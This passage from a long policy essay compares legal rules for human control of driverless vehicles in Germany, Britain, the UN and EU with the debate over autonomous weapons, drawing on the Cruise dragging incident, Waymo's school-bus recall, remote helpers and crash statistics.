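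Whether victims have a legal remedy appears to depend much more on liability rules than on whether a human was in control. A human on the *Vincennes* made the decision to fire, yet the victims' families had no claim that a court would hear. After the Tesla crash in Key Largo, a jury awarded the victims millions, although nobody at Tesla had decided anything about that junction.

Rebecca Crootof, who proposed a legal minimum for meaningful human control, has also proposed changing those rules. In *War Torts* (2016), she argues that states should be strictly liable when autonomous weapons cause serious violations of humanitarian law, even if nobody has committed a war crime. Domestic law similarly makes people pay for injuries from abnormally dangerous activities even if they took care. A 2022 article with the same title proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks, with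 or without autonomous weapons.

Under the proposal, liability in war would work somewhat as it already does on the road, and compensation would then be as weak a reason for human control of weapons as it is for human control of cars. States are unlikely to adopt it, since several of those with the most advanced weapons will not even accept binding rules on how to use them. Strict liability might also encourage less care in an army than in a car company. A manufacturer that keeps losing lawsuits becomes less profitable and harder to insure, whereas a defence ministry pays with public money and may treat compensation as one more cost of the war. Victims would also still have to show whose weapon caused the harm, which is often harder after an air strike than after a car crash.

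Crootof's proposal also does not change who is criminally guilty, and civil liability on the road has the same limit. If the Volvo's driver's seat had been empty, Herzberg's family could still have sought a settlement from Uber, but once Polk had cleared the company, prosecutors would have had no safety driver to charge.

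## Laws for vehicles without a driver: Germany and Britain

Germany and Britain have passed laws for cars with nobody in the driver's seat. To do so, they had to deal with a treaty that appeared to prohibit such cars.

### The driver in the Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic makes it easier to drive across borders by committing states to similar traffic rules. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control" it. Article 13 requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and perform any manoeuvre required of them. Article 1 defines a driver as any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals on a road.

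On its face, this duty is already an equivalent of the weapons requirement, and it is stricter than anything states agreed in Geneva in 2026. It requires a person who can act at every moment, and it binds every state that has joined. Carmakers were already worried about the wording when they sold nothing more advanced than driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, records an industry proposal for new wording because of doubts that such systems were compatible with the duty to be able to control the car.

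States amended the treaty twice. In 2016 they accepted systems that influence how a vehicle drives, provided that the systems met UN vehicle rules or that the driver could override them or switch them off, but a person still had to drive. Under Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, the requirement of a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules for vehicles and with domestic legislation on their operation. Eight governments, including Russia's, proposed the article's wording in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). The article has effect only in the territory of the state whose rules the system meets, so Germany's approval of a driverless car does not oblige France to admit it.

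The amendment also gave "control" a new meaning. In the text published by the Dutch government (2022), an automated driving system exercises "dynamic control", which means carrying out all the real-time operational and tactical functions needed to move the vehicle. These functions make up the lower two of Michon's three levels of driving and exclude only the choice of destination.

Before 2022 the treaty required a person who could control the car, and for cars with a compliant system it no longer does. States therefore seem to have given up a rule of human control. According to the memorandum attached to the proposal, the amendment "respects the Convention's substantive requirements", which would mean that they gave up nothing. That is hard to accept, because the amendment deems a driver present when nobody is driving, and lawyers need such a legal fiction only when the facts do not fit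 the rule.

It is less clear that the old rule was meant to require a human. In 1968 only humans could drive, so the drafters had no reason to decide whether a machine would suffice. Mandrioli's warning against treating an old technical necessity as a legal requirement applies here. The duties on drivers' physical and mental fitness make sense only for a human. But under Article 13 the purpose of control is care and the ability to manoeuvre, and a machine might serve that purpose as well as a person. The definition of a driver also includes someone guiding cattle, so a driver need not be inside a vehicle, and a remote operator could perhaps have satisfied the original text.

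Most plausibly, a human-control rule did exist, states valued it for safety, and they made an exception once they believed something else could provide that safety. An explanatory memorandum from the UK government (2021) presents the change this way, as allowing automated driving while still regulating its safety. Advocates can therefore no longer cite the Vienna Convention as requiring humans to control cars in all cases.

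The treaty does allow states to make such a demand in national law. According to the memorandum on the original proposal, a state may impose further requirements on how automated systems operate. A state could, for example, require a human being, as Germany had already done.

### Germany's technical supervisor

The German Act on Autonomous Driving took effect on 28 July 2021, almost a year before Article 34bis. It covers Level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas (Library of Congress, 2021). According to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021), the car no longer needs a person driving it, but a natural person, rather than a company or software, must act as its "technical supervisor".

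The timing may partly explain this. *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* (Kleemann and Arzt 2021) describes the act as the federal government's attempt to take the lead in vehicle automation through law. A government in a hurry could not wait for the treaty to change, and a car was easier to reconcile with Article 8 if a human somewhere was responsible for it.

The supervisor can deactivate the car from outside and permit certain manoeuvres, but does not steer. This is remote assistance rather than remote operation. The German Road Traffic Act sets out the procedure for a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example because a van is blocking its lane beside a solid line:

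1. The car puts itself in a minimal risk condition by stopping in the safest place it can reach and switching on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and releases the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic.
4. The car checks the manoeuvre itself and refuses to carry it out if it would endanger people.

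The supervisor must also deactivate the car without delay when it signals that this is necessary, assess its fault reports, and contact the passengers after it has stopped in a minimal risk condition. Amendments published by the Bundestag allow passengers to deactivate the car too.

The supervisor's duties in this list begin when the car sends a signal, and none of them requires watching the road. Most road emergencies would be over before the supervisor had looked at the screen, although Luther describes the supervisor as someone who can intervene in an emergency. The Tempe car first detected Elaine Herzberg less than six seconds before hitting her. The German act requires the car to deal with such a situation alone, and to stop by itself if it loses its radio link to the supervisor.

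The campaign group Article 36 asked that human control over weapons include adequate information, a positive human act and an accountable person. German law requires all three for a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule. This arrangement matches the third level on Sharkey's scale, where software proposes an action and a person must approve it. But the law requires no human act for ordinary driving, during which most fatal crashes would presumably occur.

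The German procedure sensibly has a person decide on each crossing of a solid line, so the company needs no standing policy of breaking the law. That person is looking at a stationary car and has time to think, so automation complacency is less of a danger than it was in Tempe. But someone who approves the same manoeuvre fifty times a day may soon do so by reflex, as operators of the Lavender targeting system reportedly came close to doing. The act does not restrict a supervisor to one car, so this risk depends heavily on how many supervisors the company employs.

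The fourth step makes it hard to call the whole arrangement human control. The July 2026 draft on weapons would have let only a human change a weapon's target or mission parameters. In Germany the human's permission is necessary but not sufficient, because the car must not carry out an instruction that would endanger people. This is probably the safest arrangement for a taxi, but it gives the person less authority than the word "supervisor" suggests.

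### The ban on weighing lives

German law also limits what the software may decide in a crash. The limit goes back to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. The transport ministry set up the commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, and it published 20 rules in 2017. Herde (2025), in slides for the inspection company TÜV SÜD, lists legal and ethical classification among the hurdles to automated driving in Germany until that year.

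In unavoidable accidents, the rules prioritise protecting people over animals and property. They prohibit any distinction between potential victims by personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. They also prohibit offsetting one victim against another, although the commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. The commission held that nobody can fully standardise a genuine choice between one life and another in advance, because too much depends on the situation.

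The 2021 act made part of this a technical requirement. A car with an autonomous driving function needs an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

This rule is the closest road law comes to the dignity argument against autonomous weapons, because it bans programming a car to hit a 70-year-old man instead of a 20-year-old man.

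But a human decision would not remove the objection here, although it is supposed to in the weapons debate. Choosing the victim by age would be just as objectionable if a technical supervisor in an office did it. The commission considered that a human driver who killed one person to save several others would also act unlawfully, though a court might not hold the driver culpable.

A 2006 ruling of the German Federal Constitutional Court shows where this thinking comes from. The court struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that killing the innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere objects and so violate their dignity. Campaigners against autonomous weapons object to who or what makes the decision, but the court objected to the decision itself, even though a human minister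 capable of understanding the order would have made it.

The German rule therefore bans one way of choosing and does not require human control. It resembles in form the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which also forbids a kind of selection instead of requiring somebody to supervise it. But traffic law permits nobody to kill people for what they are, whereas the law of war permits killing people because they are combatants. The ICRC would therefore still let a soldier shoot an enemy fighter whom the machine may not select.

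In practice the ban may seldom matter. The Tempe car's software failed to predict Herzberg's path, so it never reached the point of choosing between victims. The ban is also hard to apply. The Vienna Convention requires drivers to take extra care around children, elderly people and disabled people, so a good car has to respond to age. If it leaves extra room for a child on the left and so passes closer to an adult on the right, it shifts some risk from one to the other because of their ages, even though no crash is in prospect. The act forbids such weighing only once danger to life has become unavoidable, and no sensor can identify exactly when that happens.

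Another difficulty is that software trained on examples may favour the young without containing any rule that tells it to. Inspectors could detect this bias with the method that researchers used on the cyclist case. They would rerun a simulated crash with an older pedestrian, changing nothing else, and see whether the car took a different path.

British ministers have proposed a milder rule in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The sixth of its ten draft safety principles is that cars should minimise potential harm and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This would not forbid a car from comparing numbers of casualties, and it protects groups over many journeys rather than one person in one crash. A car that always hit the older of two pedestrians would still probably breach it, because elderly people would die more often.

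### Britain's law on driving without an individual

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". It passes the self-driving test if it can do this safely and legally in the places and circumstances its authorisation would cover. A car with an attentive safety driver is not travelling autonomously, however good its software, because a human is on the loop. A car that needs such monitoring to drive safely and legally therefore fails the test.

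Parliament nevertheless kept human control as the default. The act creates a new offence, headed "Road vehicles used without human control". It will be a crime to use a vehicle on a road when nobody is in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Much like Article 34bis, the act generally requires a human but makes an exception for approved machines.

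A machine has to drive well to get the exception. The transport secretary must assess cars with the help of a statement of safety principles. These principles are meant to ensure that the cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads become safer overall. Ministers have proposed to set the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver and no higher. That is still safer than the average for human drivers, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

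The phrase "careful and competent" is vague, as members of the public told the government's researchers. Some respondents wanted a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government declined, arguing that British fleets would be too small for some years to produce statistically significant results. It proposed instead to judge cars by their behaviour, including how they anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules and interact with other road users. The consultation paper mentions that the Dutch vehicle authority has tried to be more concrete. For automated lane keeping, it takes a careful and competent driver to be one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

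Under the second draft principle, self-driving vehicles should "maintain control over the vehicle at all times". This is close to Article 13 of the Vienna Convention, except that the duty falls on the vehicle instead of the driver. The government considered adding a principle about driving without human monitoring or control, but thought it was already implicit. It also left out explainability, which it expects other rules to cover. If those rules are weak, a car could qualify even though nobody can explain why it drives as it does. In that case, the Delft philosophers' tracing condition requires more than a good crash record.

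### Who has to be a person

Both countries divide the old driver's responsibilities among several parties, only some of whom must be human. In Germany an ordinance, reproduced on the traffic-law site Verkehrslexikon, adds detailed duties for the manufacturer, the keeper and the technical supervision. These are the main roles outside the factory in Germany and all the central ones in Britain:

| Role | Must be a human? | Responsible for |
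|---|---|---|
| Technical supervisor (Germany) | Yes | Releasing exceptional manoeuvres, deactivating the car |
| Keeper (Germany) | No | Maintenance, insurance, ensuring that supervision takes place |
| Authorised self-driving entity (Britain) | No | Ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test |
| Licensed operator (Britain) | No | Detecting and responding to problems when nobody on board is in charge |
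| Nominated individual (Britain) | Yes | Safety information given to the government |
| User-in-charge (Britain) | Yes | Being fit to drive and taking over when the car demands it |

The authorised self-driving entity must be of good repute, have enough money and be competent. The licensed operator of a car with no user-in-charge must meet the same requirements. The operator will presumably employ people to deal with problems, but the act does not require a particular person to approve anything the car does. The amount of human help will depend on regulations and licence conditions.

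The role of nominated individual has received less attention than the other roles but is closer to the theory of meaningful human control. Regulations may require a company to name a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company gives false information relevant to safety, or withholds information it had to provide, the nominated individual also commits the offence unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 for the aggravated offence, which applies if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that honest information would have warned of.

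This gives somebody inside the company a strong reason to find out what the car cannot do, and that person has agreed in advance to answer for it. The tracing condition requires much the same. But the crime is misleading the regulator, so if a company honestly reports a weakness in its software and the government authorises the car anyway, a death caused by that weakness involves no such offence.

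A user-in-charge is someone who sits where they could take control while an authorised feature drives. They are immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The immunity does not cover their own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge still breaks the law. Where the car can require them to take over, it must give them enough time to do so, drive safely in the meantime, and remain safe if they do not respond. Once that time runs out, the user generally loses the immunity for what happens next.

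Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues asked for this when they proposed that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability to control the system. It is unfair to blame a driver for missing a pedestrian if the law allowed them to stop watching the road. But drivers must know whether the law allows this in their car. From 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "autonomous" to market a car to British users unless the government has listed or authorised the car. "Autopilot", which the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case attacked, is not a protected term, but a separate offence of confusing users could still apply to it.

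### What Britain had put into practice by late 2026

Most of this system was not yet in operation in December 2026. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the act until Parliament has approved the safety principles, and the consultation on the draft closed only in September. In its briefing *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

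The government brought one part of the act into force early, and since 15 May 2026 companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles, with or without a safety driver. In a ministerial statement, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, Lightwood (2026) promised independent assessment and monitoring of their safety. In London the national government grants the permit, but the city's transport authority must consent. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends letting the authority license such services itself.

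Uber and the British company Wayve started London's first robotaxi service on 3 September without using the new permit. Popa explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that the cars operate under ordinary minicab licences, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible throughout the journey. By then, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. In November, LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* still described human safety drivers in the vehicles. The British act is therefore good evidence of how a legislature thinks responsibility should work without a driver, but there is no evidence yet of how well its scheme works.

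### UN vehicle rules and the EU's AI Act

Article 34bis allows a car to operate without a driver only if its automated system meets the relevant technical rules. Until 2026, there were no worldwide rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted them in June of that year. The final draft numbered the regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

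Manufacturers must run a safety management system, have their test methods evaluated, and present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the car is free from unreasonable risk. They must also monitor the cars in service. As a general concept, the system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, although no human has to drive. The forum also amended about ninety older regulations, partly to accommodate cars with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

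The sources give different expected dates for the new regulation to take effect. Connected Automated Driving gives about a month after adoption, while the British consultation paper, written shortly before the vote, gives early 2027. They may refer to different texts, since the forum had drafts of both a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, which belong to separate treaties with different procedures. UN Regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so early 2027 is the more likely date for Britain and Germany.

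These rules cover vehicle approval. Each state still decides who is liable after a crash and whether a car needs a supervisor like Germany's.

General legislation on AI could also have imposed a requirement of human control on cars. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Many of these requirements resemble those proposed for autonomous weapons.

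But the act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and it leaves motor vehicles and marine equipment largely to their own legislation. When the EU writes rules on AI safety components for those products, it must take requirements such as Article 14 into account, but Article 14 does not apply to those components directly. Europe's broadest rule on human oversight therefore does not cover military drones, and it affects driverless taxis and the equipment of autonomous ships only indirectly. It may well cover AI systems that manage traffic lights.

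Vehicles had detailed safety legislation long before the AI Act, which gave legislators a reason not to regulate them twice, so the exemption for cars does not show that the EU thinks they need no oversight. Even if Article 14 did apply, it would not necessarily put a person in charge of each car. It aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the degree of oversight it requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A manufacturer could argue that a remote team able to stop the car is enough.

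### One crash under two laws

Suppose a driverless taxi in its approved area comes up behind a parked van blocking its lane beside a solid white line. The taxi crosses the line to pass the van and kills a pedestrian who steps out in front of it. The software had detected her but, like Uber's in Tempe, predicted that she would stay where she was. Assume that the British act is fully in force and that the company has its authorisation and licence.

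In Germany the taxi must stop and request approval, because crossing the line would break a traffic rule. A technical supervisor reviews the data and approves the manoeuvre. British rules let drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so the taxi can go round the van without a human decision.

This makes little difference to compensation for the pedestrian's family, who do not have to prove in either country that a person was in control of the taxi. German law holds the keeper of a vehicle liable without proof of fault. The limit for deaths and injuries in one incident is €10 million when an autonomous function was driving, twice the ordinary amount, and the keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor. In Britain, a 2018 law made the insurer liable for damage caused by an automated vehicle, as Truck and Bus Builder's *The UK Automated Vehicles Act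 2024* (2025) notes. The insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

The supervisor's conduct matters in criminal law. German prosecutors could investigate the supervisor for negligent homicide, which carries up to five years in prison. If the pictures showed the pedestrian walking towards the gap, releasing the manoeuvre was careless. If the van hid the pavement, the supervisor may still have been careless, because the act allows a release only when the data are good enough to judge the manoeuvre. The supervisor's best defence would be that the pictures looked complete and that the car was supposed to make its own check.

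That defence might succeed, but the supervisor is in a weak position. The main cause of the death was a faulty prediction by software that somebody else wrote. German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, although authorities can fine a company through administrative proceedings. To convict an engineer, prosecutors would have to trace the prediction back to one person's carelessness, perhaps years earlier, whereas they can easily tie the supervisor's decision to a specific person and time. Requiring a human to approve the manoeuvre creates this danger, which Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes well.

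In Britain, nobody would have driven the taxi or approved the manoeuvre, so nobody could be charged with bad driving. The regulator would ask whether the car's behaviour would have been an offence if a person had been in control, assuming nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. If so, the regulator could fine the authorised self-driving entity, order it to compensate people or change the software, and suspend the authorisation. Separate inspectors would look for the cause without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does.

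Someone could still go to prison. The aggravated offence could apply if engineers knew that the software misjudged people standing beside parked vans and the company left this out of its safety information. Gross negligence could also be prosecuted as manslaughter under the general law. But if the company was careful and candid and the prediction failed anyway, the result in Britain is compensation, an investigation and probably a correction to every car in the fleet, with no one guilty. This is arguably the more honest result, since nobody did anything blameworthy, though it will not satisfy people who think a death on the road calls for a culprit.

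If a person sat in the taxi's driver's seat with a feature engaged that allowed them to stop watching, in Britain they would be a user-in-charge, immune unless the taxi had demanded that they take over and the time to do so had run out. In Germany, under rules from 2017, they would still count as the driver. They could look away from the road but would have to stay alert enough to take over on request or when the need was obvious, and a court would decide whether the pedestrian had made it obvious. In the robotaxis that carried passengers in London in autumn 2026, the licensed driver would be responsible for the whole journey, as Vasquez was in Tempe.

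## Driverless taxis in service: remote helpers and the safety record

Taxis in several American cities, unlike those in London, already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. By November 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing more than half a million such rides a week, according to Nusca (2026) in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. The service still depends on people, including remote workers in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines who answer questions from the cars' software.

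### What the helpers can do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about remote helpers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only advise, and that the software follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. According to Waymo's letter, when a taxi meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, the software sends a request to whichever trained helper is free. The helper answers a question or proposes a path, and the software may reject the advice. Meanwhile the car keeps driving itself. Helpers take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer, and the software has usually resolved the problem by then.

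This is remote assistance. Tesla also allows remote operation as a last resort:

| Company | Where the helpers work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No | 150 (US), 250 (Philippines) |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
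| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the helper, 80 back |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |

Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

In a letter to Markey, Waymo said that it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles. It declined to give its ratio of helpers to vehicles, calling it confidential, but these figures imply roughly one helper for every 43 vehicles. The number of vehicles on the road per helper would be lower, since some are parked or charging.

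The delays in the table come mostly from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which warns that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay matters for Tesla's remote operation but much less for advice, because the helper needs several seconds to read the question. For the same reason, helpers could hardly prevent a sudden collision like the one in Tempe.

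None of the seven companies would disclose how often its helpers step in, which is a more serious omission. Motional said only that the share of its requests involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%, without giving the number of requests. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that the question is whether the taxi and its helper *together* are safe enough (Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*). That seems right, and it means we can't treat a taxi's crash record as the record of software working alone.

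### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and began the usual response of pulling over out of traffic. The woman was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet.

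No helper ordered this manoeuvre, and it was probably over before one could have stopped it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and reported in January 2024 that an early video clip sent to the company showed the impact but not the dragging. By the next morning staff had the full recording, and more than 100 employees knew what had happened before the company's meetings with regulators that day. Cruise's representatives tried to play the video at the meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and did not describe the dragging.

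California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The criminal case concerned what Cruise concealed about the crash, and in that respect resembled the British offence of misleading the regulator. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

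This crash is among the best arguments for having a human in the car. Pulling over is the standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it made the victim's injuries worse. Engineers who worked on the investigation concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

A remote helper can do some of that checking as long as the car stays still. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. A helper in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries.

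### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped correctly for a bus, calculated that they were blocking its way, and drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In the Delft philosophers' terms, the software was tracking a real human reason, that cars should not obstruct buses, but gave it priority over the safety of children.

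The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. The company knew of 12 citations for the fault and no collisions.

The correction did not end the problem. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after the updates. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet give a probable cause, describes another incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. Its software sent a helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the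 car drove past the extended stop arms.

The companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard failed here, presumably because the helper was asked to confirm a fact that the software could not establish with confidence. Markey's office has criticised Waymo for using helpers abroad, but this one was in the United States. A rule requiring human approval before a car passes a bus would not have prevented this, since the car had stopped and a human told it, in effect, to go. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

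### The crash record

Waymo publishes crash data for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares them with a benchmark for human drivers, based on police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers adjust the benchmark for the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most, and raise its injury figure because drivers do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

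| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury in a crash with a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

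The counts in the first three rows are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages. The intervals were calculated from the counts using the standard (Poisson) formula for rare events. They treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

The reported reduction in Waymo's injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction over the company's first 7.1 million miles. A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found a 79% reduction, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

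Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same places. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

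The advantage over human drivers varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the taxis crashed 76% less often in Phoenix and 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin they crashed 4% more often, though the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash over different periods, but the gap between them is still a reason not to quote any single percentage as the safety of driverless cars.

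Critics have several other objections. The taxis drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparisons also leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). None of the cities gets much snow. The taxis also often travel empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt. Waymo has a good answer to this last point. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did.

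Fatal crashes are too rare to compare yet. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American rate as 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be three or four over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

The benchmark covers all human drivers, good and bad, so Waymo's figures do not show directly that its taxis match the *careful and competent* driver of the British proposals. Waymo says it cannot build a comparable crash rate for alert, sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. All of this evidence concerns Waymo. Its competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

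### If control is a means to safety

Even with these reservations, the record supports an argument against requiring a human driver. By Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same miles would have had about 840 more crashes with injuries. Where driverless taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do, requiring a driver causes injuries, so legislators need a reason other than safety to require one there.

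The argument covers only what the researchers measured, which excludes snow, freeways, and companies that keep their mileage secret. It also doesn't support removing the helpers, because they were on duty for all of those 271 million miles. They probably prevented few collisions directly, given how long they take to answer, but they may have kept cars out of situations where collisions were likely. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how often they use helpers and what happens when no helper answers.

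Nobody can make the same argument for weapons at present. A comparable figure would require armies to publish how many times a weapon selected a target and how many of those selections were wrong, but they generally keep such data secret. It would also require knowing how often soldiers choose wrongly in similar conditions, and a soldier who decides not to shoot usually leaves no record. A US Senate committee wants the Pentagon to keep a register of failures, which would help in counting errors, but calculating an error rate also requires the number of uses.

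Errors are also harder to count for weapons than for taxis. It is easy to establish whether an airbag inflated, but governments and relatives may dispute for years whether a dead man was a fighter. The uncertainty behind Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default has therefore shrunk a great deal for taxis on city streets, but the public has little evidence that it has shrunk for weapons.

### Disasters too rare to appear in the averages

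Earlier in 2023, Cruise had published a favourable comparison with human drivers covering its first million driverless miles. It did not help predict that a car might drag someone it had just hit. Waymo's record is more than 200 times as long but has the same limitation. If a kind of disaster has never happened in 271 million miles, statisticians can rule out with 95% confidence only rates above about one in 90 million miles. In February Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, so a disaster at that rate would happen about every five months.

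This is a good reason for caution about expanding quickly. It is a weaker reason for putting drivers back, since human drivers cause disasters too and putting them back would almost certainly cause more ordinary crashes. The rare events would outweigh those crashes only if they were very bad and of a kind that a driver would usually prevent. The Cruise crash was of that kind, but a rule that a car must not move after hitting a person would address it with much less harm.

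### One fault in thousands of cars

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes independently, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. A single release spread the school-bus fault across Waymo's fleet. A correction can spread just as widely, which is an advantage over human drivers such as those who passed the bus in Austin, who cannot all be corrected at once.

But corrections do not always work. In July 2026 Waymo reported that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). It had paused freeway rides after incidents in May, and it gradually resumed them from late July. Then several cars entered an active construction closure, and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the taxis an "imminent hazard" on freeways and banned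 them there until Waymo could show that they responded safely. Nusca reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, though it kept testing with specialists at the wheel.

Someone therefore needs the power to stop the whole fleet when its cars share a fault. This is a different form of human control from having a driver in each car, and California's regulator used it without waiting for a fatal crash.

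### People who never agreed to the risk

Unlike passengers, children crossing in front of a school bus have not chosen to be exposed to driverless taxis. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. According to Community Impact (2025), a district spokesperson said Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused". The company believed that its updated software already handled school buses better than human drivers did.

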